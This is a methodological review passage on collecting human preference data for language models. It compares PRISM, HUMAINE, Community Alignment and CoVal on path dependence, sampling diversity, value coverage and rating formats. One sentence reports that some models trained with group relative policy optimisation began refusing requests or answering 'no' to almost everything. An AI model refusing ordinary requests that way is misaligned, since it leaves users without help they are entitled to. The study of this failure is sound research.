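Pooling all the turns would also distort comparisons between models, because only people who liked a model best go on to rate it again. Suppose ten people rate a model in the opening turn. Eight give it 30 and prefer another model, while two give it 80 and like it best. Its average is 40. Those two continue for two more turns, see two of its answers each turn and rate them all 80. The model now has 18 ratings with an average of about 58, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Kirk and colleagues avoid this in their rankings by using only opening prompts.

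In HUMAINE, participants saw two models side by side, labelled A and B. Each message went to both models, which replied in parallel. Participants had to complete at least three turns before they could compare the models on the five criteria, choosing A, B or a tie for each.

Petrova and colleagues chose to send the same messages to both models because separate conversations would diverge. If one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the user will ask them different follow-up questions. By the end, she would be comparing two conversations on different subjects, partly because of her own questions.

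The drawback is that a shared message may suit only one of the models, which then has an advantage in the next turn. Suppose a woman asks for help with a eulogy for her aunt. Model A asks what the aunt was like, and model B writes a draft. If she replies that her aunt loved gardening and hated fuss, she has answered A's question, but B has to guess whether she wants a new draft. If she instead asks for a shorter second paragraph, A has no paragraph to shorten.

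People may tend to write messages that fit the answers of the model they already like. A small early preference could grow during the conversation, because the favourite keeps receiving messages that suit it. Petrova and colleagues didn't measure this effect. It could differ between groups, for example if older people are more likely to answer a model's questions and younger people to ask for revisions.

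Because participants give a single verdict at the end, they can judge qualities that only show over several turns, such as whether a model adapts to what the user has said. But the verdict doesn't show when a participant made up her mind. If one person preferred model B for its opening answer and another preferred it for its final one, their verdicts would look the same in the data.

In Community Alignment, annotators chose among four answers in each of two to four turns. Some conversations opened with a preset prompt, but annotators wrote every later prompt. All four answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so researchers can't use the dataset to rank models. They can still use it to study which kinds of answer people prefer, to the extent that the four answers differ.

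In describing the procedure, Zhang and colleagues don't specify which of the four answers became part of the conversation when the annotator sent the next message. The natural choice is the one the annotator preferred, as in Anthropic's earlier helpful-and-harmless collection. The dataset includes the full text of each turn and the annotator's choice, so a researcher could check which answer later turns build on.

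If the preferred answer continues the conversation, an annotator's early choices affect the later turns, which matters to anyone who wants to use those turns. Suppose two people open with the same prompt about a difficult decision at work. One picks an answer that recommends talking to family, and the other picks one that recommends listing priorities. The first might then ask how to raise the subject with her husband, and the second how to compare two salaries. Their next choices will differ, but they will be choosing between different answers. If a default answer had continued the conversation instead, annotators might have had to reply to one they had just rejected.

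Annotators can be strictly compared only on the opening turn. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons in 90,256 conversations, about 2.6 per conversation. At most 62,295 of these comparisons (27%) use a preset prompt. For the rest, an annotator wrote the prompt, and usually no one else saw the same answers.

Every multi-turn design has the same problem of path dependence. Conversations diverge when people write follow-up messages that suit the answers they get, but if researchers keep the messages identical, some will fit the answers badly. CoVal has only one turn, so it avoids the problem and its rankings are easier to compare across people. However, it contains no evidence about how people want a longer conversation to go.

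### Length and speed

Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to reply in no more than 50 words, because people often prefer longer answers and because reading four long ones in every opening turn is tiring. The limit keeps differences in length small, but longer answers still received somewhat higher ratings.

The 50-word limit on answers affects what participants could express a preference about. Fifty words are enough to say that abortion is wrong and give a reason, but barely enough to explain the main positions and how people defend them. A participant who values a thorough survey of the arguments may have rated balanced answers poorly in PRISM because she saw only vague summaries. Her ratings would then wrongly suggest that she dislikes balance. The limit may also hide differences between models that show mainly in long answers, so PRISM's results may not apply to products without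 such a limit.

HUMAINE used the models' default settings, so participants saw answers closer to those ordinary users get. Their verdicts may therefore partly reflect the length of the answers. They may also reflect speed, because both answers appeared on screen as the models produced them, whereas PRISM's participants saw only finished answers. Someone might reasonably prefer the faster model, but that preference is unrelated to the content of its answers.

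### Which models meet

HUMAINE ranked 28 models but could show each participant only two at a time. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm called TrueSkill to choose the pairs. It estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every result. It then selects pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

This saves effort because a predictable result teaches little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison provides about the gap between two scores is

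$$I = p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the chance that the first model wins. For an even match, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one model wins 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ignoring ties, researchers would need almost three times as many comparisons of the second pair to estimate its gap equally precisely.

Adaptive pairing makes the raw results harder to interpret. A strong model mostly meets other strong models, so it may win only slightly more than half its comparisons, as may a weak model that mostly meets other weak ones. Analysts therefore can't just count wins and need a method that accounts for the strength of each opponent, such as the Bradley-Terry model.

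The algorithm also makes people appear to disagree more than they would about a typical pair of models, because it looks for pairs that are likely to split participants. Suppose people agree almost completely that five models are good and five are bad, but find the good ones hard to tell apart. An algorithm that keeps matching good models with each other will collect many split verdicts and few near-unanimous ones.

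Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each of their 22 demographic groups, so the algorithm may have chosen different pairs of models for different groups. This affects some simple comparisons, such as how often each group declared a tie. Participants aged 55 and over declared an overall tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. The researchers interpret this as greater indecision among older people, but it might also arise if the older groups saw more closely matched pairs. Comparing tie rates for the same pairs of models would help settle this.

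### What repeated judgements are worth

In PRISM, 1,396 people made 27,172 comparisons, with a median of 19 per person. Each comparison is one conversation turn in which a person rated two to four answers. Someone who likes short answers in one conversation will probably like them in the next, so a second comparison from that person adds less information about the population than a first comparison from someone new. Statisticians call such data nested because the judgements are grouped by person.

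The usual correction is the design effect. If each person makes *m* comparisons, and any two comparisons by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

The correlation measures how much more alike one person's judgements are than judgements by different people. For example, a researcher might ask how often people choose the answer that takes a side. If the correlation were 0, a person's other choices would not help predict her next one. If it were 1, each person would always take the same option, so her first choice would be enough to predict the rest.

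Assume a correlation of 0.1, which is an illustration and not a measurement from PRISM. With 19 comparisons per person, the design effect is 1 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.8. The 27,172 comparisons then carry as much information about the population's average preference as 27,172 / 2.8, or about 9,700, comparisons from separate people. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

| Within-person correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent comparisons |
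|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 27,172 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 14,300 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 1,400 |

With a correlation of 1, the answer is close to the number of people, as it should be.

PRISM's comparisons are also grouped by conversation. Turns in the same conversation share a topic and, after the opening turn, a model. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 within a conversation and 0.1 between different conversations by the same person. At 3.4 turns per conversation, each comparison has on average 2.4 others in its own conversation and 15.6 in the person's other conversations. The design effect rises to 1 + 2.4 × 0.3 + 15.6 × 0.1 = 3.28, and the equivalent number of independent comparisons falls to about 8,300.

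The correction makes little practical difference for PRISM as a whole. If half of all choices favour the answer that takes a side, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points when every comparison is treated as independent, and 1.0 with a design effect of 2.8. The correction matters much more for small groups. Fifty people from one country would supply about 950 comparisons, and the margin would grow from 3.2 to 5.3 points. A five-point gap between this group and the rest of the sample might look real only without the correction. In their topic analysis, Kirk and colleagues allowed for repeated answers by clustering each person's conversations when calculating standard errors.

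The correction also changes how the datasets compare in size. Community Alignment has nearly nine times as many comparisons as PRISM, but with a median of 67 per person, its design effect at the same correlation is 7.6. Its 233,319 comparisons are therefore equivalent to about 30,700 independent ones, roughly three times PRISM's corrected total. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249, and this unevenness lowers the corrected total further unless analysts give each person equal weight. HUMAINE has only about 24,000 comparisons, but they came from 23,404 people, so the correction barely reduces their number. For estimating an average preference, HUMAINE's data could be nearly as informative as Community Alignment's, which has almost ten times as many comparisons.

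Extra judgements from each person help with personalisation. Suppose that half the time, someone prefers the answer that takes a side. Nineteen comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within about 22 percentage points, and 67 are enough to estimate it to within about 12. HUMAINE has only one comparison for most of its participants, which is almost no help in predicting what they would choose next time.

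## Which answers people can choose from

Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues argue that in most preference datasets these answers are too alike to reveal how people's values differ.

If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one still has to pick among them. She and an atheist might both choose the warmest. The dataset then records agreement between two people who wanted different things, and a model trained on it learns only that people like warmth.

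### Drawing answers at random

Developers usually obtain candidates by temperature sampling, which means drawing each answer independently from a model. The model builds an answer one word at a time and gives every possible next word *i* a score $z_i$. The temperature *T* controls how these scores turn into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins its reply to the grieving user with "Remember" 90% of the time and "May" 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of replies beginning with "Remember" rises to about 99%, and at 2 it falls to 75%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score.

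A higher temperature makes the wording more varied, but the values in the answers may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" and sampled four replies at a temperature of 1. All four began with "Of course!" and included a question about what was on the user's mind.

Independent draws rarely produce an uncommon kind of answer. If a model gives a religious reply to the grieving user with probability *q* and a secular one otherwise, the chance that a set of four contains both kinds is

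$$1 - (1-q)^4 - q^4$$

When *q* is 50%, about 88% of sets contain both a religious and a secular reply. The share falls to 34% when *q* is 10% and to 4% when *q* is 1%. At 1%, someone who made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, would have on average fewer than three chances to choose between a religious and a secular reply, even if every prompt were about grief.

### A survey of 15,000 people

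To find out whether models leave out answers that many people want, Zhang and colleagues classified values along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international survey with questions on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found these dimensions using factor analysis, a method for identifying a few patterns behind many answers.

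The first Inglehart-Welzel dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, while people with secular-rational values give these less weight and are more open to social change. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in public decisions.

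Zhang and colleagues first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of Community Alignment's five countries. Participants judged ready-made answers to ten prompts and could describe a better one if none suited them. They also wrote their ideal answers to four more prompts. The researchers also considered a dimension about gender roles and family and another about individualism and collectivism, but the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated participants' preferences most clearly.

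For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries, matching the national population on age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of them and chose the best of four answers to each.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Meta model that later supplied Community Alignment's answers, wrote all four answers. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers that reflected different perspectives on a dimension, then hand-picked one for each end of the dimension and one that was balanced. They favoured sets whose answers were clearly distinct and equally plausible. In 70% of the sets, the answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

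The researchers gave each answer 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their points. Scores were distributed in much the same way in every country, with most people near the middle but many clearly in each of the four quadrants that the two dimensions form.

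This is good evidence that people split when they can choose between clearly different values. It doesn't show how often they would split in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose contrasting answers.

The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. The American scores are therefore based on the minority of choices in which people preferred another answer.

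Zhang and colleagues explain that the default answer was generally secular-rational or self-expressive. Participants therefore often had two answers at that end of the dimension and only one at the other, so including the default would skew the scores. With the default included, Zhang and colleagues report that scores lean towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in each country still fall on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stay balanced.

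People therefore still disagree when the default choices are put back in the data. But most American choices went to the default, the kind of answer that Zhang and colleagues consider too narrow. Its popularity is also evidence that a model's usual answers suit people well. Some people may have liked it for its clarity, since Llama had written the other three answers to represent a position.

Dropping these choices also leaves little data on each person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. If Americans chose the default 61% of the time on those prompts too, five or six choices per person would remain, on average, to place them on both axes. With so few choices, people with the same tastes can get different averages by chance.

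### Twenty-one models on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and let them answer freely. They collected 20 answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one from the survey and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. The researchers then scored the models from 0 to 1, as they had scored people.

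The researchers gave the judge each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first answer. On the survey answers, which they had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at or above both. If the lowest scores had been 0.6 and 0.7, for example, someone with 0.8 on both axes would count, but someone with 0.8 and 0.5 would not. They found that 41% of people met this test and concluded that the models' answers align with only 41% of human preferences.

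Fifty-nine percent of people scored lower than every model on at least one axis, meaning their choices were more traditional or more survival-oriented. If the axes were unrelated, this would correspond to about 36% of people scoring lower than every model on each axis.

The 41% figure counts people as aligned even if their scores are far above every model's, so it doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. A single unusually traditional model would also raise the figure by lowering the minimum. The figure comes from the analysis without default choices. Including them would probably raise it, because they move people's scores towards the models' scores.

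Models' scores and people's scores also aren't fully comparable. A person who always chose the balanced answer would score 0.5, but a model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced one would score close to 1, because the judge almost always had to name one answer as more secular. Each model's score averages over many more prompts than a person's, so it varies less by chance. For both reasons, the models probably look somewhat more extreme and more alike than they are. Still, errors would have to be large to explain why nearly all of the models lean the same way on both axes.

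The pattern was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, most models stayed in the same quadrant but were more spread out. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. Asked in Hindi, it wrote that Wikipedia removes economic barriers to knowledge, checks its information and saves time. This might reflect different values in the Hindi text the model learned from, or the model might have given plainer answers because its command of Hindi is weaker.

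The 21 models date from early 2025 or earlier and include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41% figure applies to that generation of models, and only a new test could show whether it holds for later ones.

### Generating the answers together

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing independent draws with negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a short prompt that asks the model to write four responses in a single output that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes the responses in sequence, each one can depend on those before it.

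GPT-4o now gave the procrastinating user four kinds of reply. One said that slowing down for a conversation is valuable in itself. Another suggested talking through the task instead, and a third proposed working on it for five minutes.

The researchers tested both methods on the survey's everyday prompts. With temperature sampling, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. With negatively-correlated sampling, these figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither dimension. Secular-rational and self-expression answers did not become rarer.

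If traditional answers were equally likely on every prompt, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of independently drawn answers were traditional. Reaching 60% by drawing more answers would take about 23 per prompt, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare. Even with the new method, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

So models can produce traditional answers but rarely do so by default. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a similar gap in simpler tasks. Instruction-tuned models can correctly describe a whole distribution in a single reply, but they collapse to one answer when asked to draw from it at random. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution.

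Preference data may be one cause of this collapse. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), annotators tend to prefer familiar, typical text, so training on their choices makes a model's answers more alike. If so, the problem compounds, because a model trained on one preference dataset gives annotators of the next a narrower range of answers to choose from.

In Community Alignment's opening turns, Llama wrote three of the four answers together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together. Including the default lets researchers see how often people prefer it to the alternatives. But the coverage figures come from sets of four answers written together, so coverage is probably lower in the opening turns, which are best suited to comparing annotators.

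### Testing what a model can learn

More varied answers matter only if a model can learn more from them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three versions of the candidate answers:

- four answers drawn independently from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from its 21 models
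- four answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together

The choices came from a version of the GPT-4o judge instead of PRISM's participants. For each of the four values, the judge picked the answer that best expressed it, as if an annotator cared about nothing else. This produced four artificial annotators with known preferences, one for each end of the two dimensions.

They then tried to teach these preferences to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using four methods:

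- **Prompt steering** puts ten examples of preferred answers into the model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation** makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.
- **Group relative policy optimisation** has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

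The researchers applied the last two methods after supervised fine-tuning. The judge then compared the new answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training made no overall difference. The table gives the range across the three training methods and both models, leaving out prompt steering:

| Value to learn | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, answers written together |
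|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a rise from close to chance to around 70–90%. That summary fits the results for traditional and survival values well, but the gains for secular-rational values were much smaller, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Drawing answers from 21 models instead of one helped a little with survival values, but much less than having one model write its answers together.

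Prompt steering gave less consistent results. With answers written together, it reached 86% for self-expression on the larger model but only 43% for survival values on the smaller one, down from 49% with PRISM's original answers. That drop is the one exception to the researchers' claim that the new method improved every result.

The most informative comparison is between the first and last columns, because Llama generated the answers in both and the same judge labelled them. When four answers hardly differ in how traditional they are, the judge's choice among them is close to arbitrary, so a model can learn little from it.

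In some runs, however, the training settings differed too. With group relative policy optimisation, some models trained on independently drawn answers began to refuse requests, or to reply "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which also limits how much a model can learn. But the gains remained where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, for example, the smaller model won 51% of the time after training on independently drawn answers and 83% after training on answers written together.

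### One judge for labels and scores

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. If it mistakes formal writing for traditional values, a trained model can score higher by writing more formally. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a model could learn a given preference, whatever it was. If a model can't learn even the judge's own preference from independently drawn answers, the answers are the problem. This argument is convincing for the negative result but weaker for the positive one, because the judge's approval doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the new answers. Testing that would require human annotators to compare them.

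Some trained models may also have learned to announce a viewpoint. The smaller Llama was steered towards secular-rational values with examples written together. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, it began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later called itself a critical thinker. A judge looking for signs of reason might reward this, but many secular people would find it irritating.

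The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions also leave out many values. Zhang and colleagues say they chose these two dimensions as a minimum test, because a dataset meant to capture diverse values should at least reveal differences on two of the broadest known ones. They accept that their positive result is less secure, since they would need to show that the new method helps with many other preferences.

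### One model's idea of diversity

When a single model writes all the answers, annotators can choose only among the values expressed in those answers. A reply it writes to sound traditional might be a stereotype. A religious annotator who dislikes a stilted reply full of blessings may choose a better-written secular one, and researchers could then wrongly conclude from the dataset that she prefers secular answers.

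The researchers' own examples show signs of this. In the sets for "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", one of Llama's replies began "As someone who values productivity". Most of the others differed in whether they encouraged the user to rest or to get back to work. That is a real difference in attitude, but it covers only a small part of people's disagreements about how to live.

For Community Alignment, the researchers told Llama not to use openings such as "As a" or "From the perspective of". This removes the most obvious labels, but the answers may still be caricatures. Zhang and colleagues reply that the sets often include values outside the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and that future work with the dataset will be the best test of the method. Another useful check would be to ask people who hold a value whether they would want to read the answer meant to express it. Agarwal and colleagues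 manually checked the survey-derived pairs in PLURAL for generic stereotypes, relying on their own judgement.

### How alike models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models resemble one another even outside questions of values. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they might all have come from one if every model had its own style. This supports the finding that adding models is a weak way to add variety, although it reveals little about which values the answers express.

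In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of this work. They object that *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained when they allowed for this, and they don't settle whether the models are too alike. They find that prompting reliably makes answers more diverse, which fits the results of negatively-correlated sampling.

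How much excess agreement a study finds between models can depend on its baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed far more than their accuracy alone would predict. But once the researchers accounted for differences in question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

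They also found that the result depends on which models are in the sample. When OpenAI's models were analysed alone, they looked unrelated, because without different models for comparison, their shared mistakes seemed to come from hard questions. Their similarity became visible as more varied models were added.

Value scores may have a similar problem. If almost any sensible answer to a request for productivity tips counts as secular-rational, agreement among models partly reflects the prompt. Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing models with people, who did choose other answers to the same prompts. As Jo and colleagues point out, anyone using a human baseline has to decide which people to include and what counts as diversity among them. Here, the baseline is adults in five countries who chose among answers that researchers had selected for their contrast.

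A user's own message can narrow the range of answers further. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's comments in real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered a narrower range of views once a user had revealed her own belief. This is a particular concern when annotators write their own prompts, because someone who asks why abortion is wrong may receive four answers that all favor her view, and her choice among them would give little evidence of which views she would reject.

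### Other ways to get varied answers

One alternative is verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model to list several answers with a probability for each, then drawing from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this works about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers when asked for up to 100 at once, and 87% with verbalized sampling. Llama 8B did slightly better with verbalized sampling, at 94% against 92%. These questions didn't test values, but the result suggests that the main benefit comes from writing the answers together, with or without probabilities.

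Developers can also change the model or filter its output. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid answers, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data. But a rare answer may differ from common ones only in style, so neither method guarantees a wider range of values.

Datasets can also use answers that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets from Reddit comments, removing near-duplicates and then selecting comments that differ in meaning, emotional tone and popularity. Real comments avoid one model's stereotypes, but they express only what Reddit users choose to post. They also read differently from a chatbot's answers, so annotators might be choosing between styles of writing.

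Zhang and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in their exploratory study. They let participants describe the answer they wanted when none of the options suited them. Writing a description takes more effort than clicking, so people would probably skip it often in a large dataset, but even occasional descriptions would show researchers which views their candidate sets were missing.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

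The number of answers people compare at once also limits what researchers can learn. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that researchers can learn whether preferences for different answers are correlated if people pick the best of three answers, but not if they pick the better of two.

A vote among three answers can distinguish between preferences that produce identical pairwise results. Suppose people compare a religious reply and two secular ones, two at a time, and every pair splits them 50 to 50. There are at least two possible explanations. People may see three unrelated answers, in which case each would win about a third of the votes if all three appeared together. Or the two secular replies may be near-copies, and half the people want a religious reply while the other half want a secular one but don't care which. The religious reply would then win 50% of the three-way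 vote and the secular ones 25% each. Community Alignment, CoVal and PRISM's opening turns can provide this kind of evidence because they show more than two answers at once.

A more varied set can also change which answer seems most popular. Suppose 100 people rank three answers as follows:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |
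| 5 | B | A | C |

People prefer answer A to B by 55 to 45, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 90 to 10. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins an average of 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so B ranks first. If preferences stay the same but C is rare, so that A and B are each compared with the other nine times out of ten, A wins 55.5% and B wins 49.5%, so A ranks first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the mix of alternatives could change the ranking of answers. The researchers ranked the answers to each question by their average chance of beating the alternatives, then varied how often each alternative appeared. This could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23 percentage points of the appearances from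 some answers to others was enough.

Negatively-correlated sampling makes such a shift on purpose by showing rare answers more often. This helps researchers discover who wants them, but it also makes an answer's overall win rate depend partly on the mix the researchers chose. For Community Alignment's shared prompts, analysts can reduce this problem by counting how many people chose each answer from the same set of four. Even then, two similar answers can split the votes of people who would have been happy with either.

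## Recording judgements as ratings, rankings and reasons

Two annotators who see the same answers may appear to agree or disagree depending on how researchers ask them to respond. Each format keeps some information about a judgement and loses the rest:

| Format | Example | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of two | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | The preferred answer | Indifference, strength of preference, whether either answer is good |
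| Choice with ties | HUMAINE | The preferred answer, or no preference | Strength of preference, the reason for a tie |
| Best of four | Community Alignment | The favourite | The order of the other three |
| Ranking of four | CoVal | The order of all four | The gaps between answers, whether any is good |
| Slider | PRISM | Order, gaps and overall level | A unit that means the same to everyone |
| Written reasons | PRISM, CoVal, Community Alignment | Considerations the researchers didn't foresee | Whatever the annotator didn't think to mention |

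### Choices and ties

Forced choices can make indifference look like disagreement. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Thirty prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 have no preference. If those 60 have to choose and pick at random, about 60 people in total will be recorded as preferring A and 40 as preferring B, although only 10 prefer B.

HUMAINE avoids this by letting participants declare a tie on each of its five criteria. Petrova and colleagues report tie rates of 65% for trust, ethics and safety and 10% for the overall winner. The rate for communication style was 17–20% in all age groups, but the rate for task performance and reasoning rose from 32% among participants under 35 to 39% among those aged 55 and over. The researchers suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do.

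A tie may mean that the participant found both models equally good, equally bad, or good in different ways that were hard to weigh against each other. It may also mean that the conversation never touched on the quality in question. HUMAINE has one button for all of these, so the 65% figure doesn't show how many people thought the models equally trustworthy and how many had no basis for judging. PRISM's questions about particular qualities include a "not applicable" option, so people with no basis for judging can be counted separately.

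To turn choices and ties into scores, Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with a third outcome:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z} \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z} \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Here η is model A's advantage over model B for one participant, and ν controls how common ties are on a given criterion. When the models are evenly matched (η = 0), a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22, and a tie rate of 65% to about 3.7.

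If A has an advantage of 0.5, then with the lower ν, A wins 67% of comparisons, B wins 24% and 9% are ties. With the higher ν, A wins 28%, B wins 10% and 62% are ties. Among people who choose a winner, 73% pick A in both cases. The formula can therefore recover the same advantage from either set of results, but it needs more comparisons with the higher ν because fewer of them have a winner.

The statistical model uses one tie parameter, ν, per criterion, shared by all demographic groups. Older participants choose ties more often, and with a shared ν the formula can only fit this as weaker preferences between the AI models. Their preferences may in fact be weaker, but they may also be equally strong, with older participants simply more willing to choose a tie.

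### Rankings and sliders

A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, while choosing only the best one gives three. But someone who finds all four answers offensive can give the same ranking as someone who likes them all. A ranking also doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place is tiny or huge.

PRISM used a slider to capture these differences. Participants placed each answer between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100. It didn't display the number, because people might otherwise have tried to match their earlier numbers.

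Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for collecting ratings with a slider. A slider encourages people to respond subjectively and lets them show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Researchers can also convert ratings into rankings but can't recover ratings from rankings, so collecting ratings lets them compare the two for training reward models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which makes a person's ratings noisier, and that scores from different people are harder to compare than their rankings.

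### Same ranking, different scores

Suppose Maya and Tom both rank three answers A, B, C. Maya is generous and uses a narrow part of the slider. Tom is harsher and uses a wider part:

| Answer | Maya's score | Tom's score | Average | Standardised score, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 65 | 80 | +1 |
| B | 85 | 45 | 65 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 25 | 50 | −1 |

Maya gives her least favourite answer a higher score than Tom gives his favourite. If an analyst labels scores of 80 and above "high" and scores of 60 and below "low", answer B is high for Maya and low for Tom. They seem to disagree about B, although both rank it second.

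Raw averages can mislead in a similar way. If Maya represents younger people and Tom older people, the averages of 85 and 45 could mean that older people dislike the answers, or only that they give lower scores. And if only Tom rates A and only Maya rates C, C scores 75 and A scores 65, even though both of them would prefer A. PRISM assigns models to participants at random, so this is unlikely to distort its overall results much, but in a group of 20 people a few generous raters could skew the averages.

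Averaging ratings gives more influence to people who use more of the slider. Suppose Maya scores response A 95 and response B 85, while Tom scores them 45 and 65. Each prefers a different response, but B has the higher average, 75 to 70, because Tom's scores are further apart than Maya's.

A common remedy is to standardise each person's scores. The analyst subtracts the person's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation of that person's scores:

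$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i}{s_i}$$

In this formula, $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s score for answer *j*. Maya's average is 85 and her standard deviation is 10, while Tom's are 45 and 20. The formula converts both sets of scores to +1, 0 and −1, so the apparent disagreement disappears.

Standardising can also remove real differences between people. Maya may have been delighted with all three answers and Tom may have found them all poor, but standardising gives everyone an average of zero, so it can't show that one group is less satisfied than another. It also removes differences in strength of preference. Someone who barely distinguishes three answers and scores them 82, 81 and 80 gets the same +1, 0 and −1 as someone who scores them 90, 50 and 10.

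A standardised score also depends on which other answers the person saw. An average answer gets a negative score from someone who otherwise saw excellent ones. In PRISM, the later turns of each conversation add ratings of a model the person already liked, which raises the average that the analyst subtracts. Using only opening turns would avoid this but would leave at most about 23 ratings per person.

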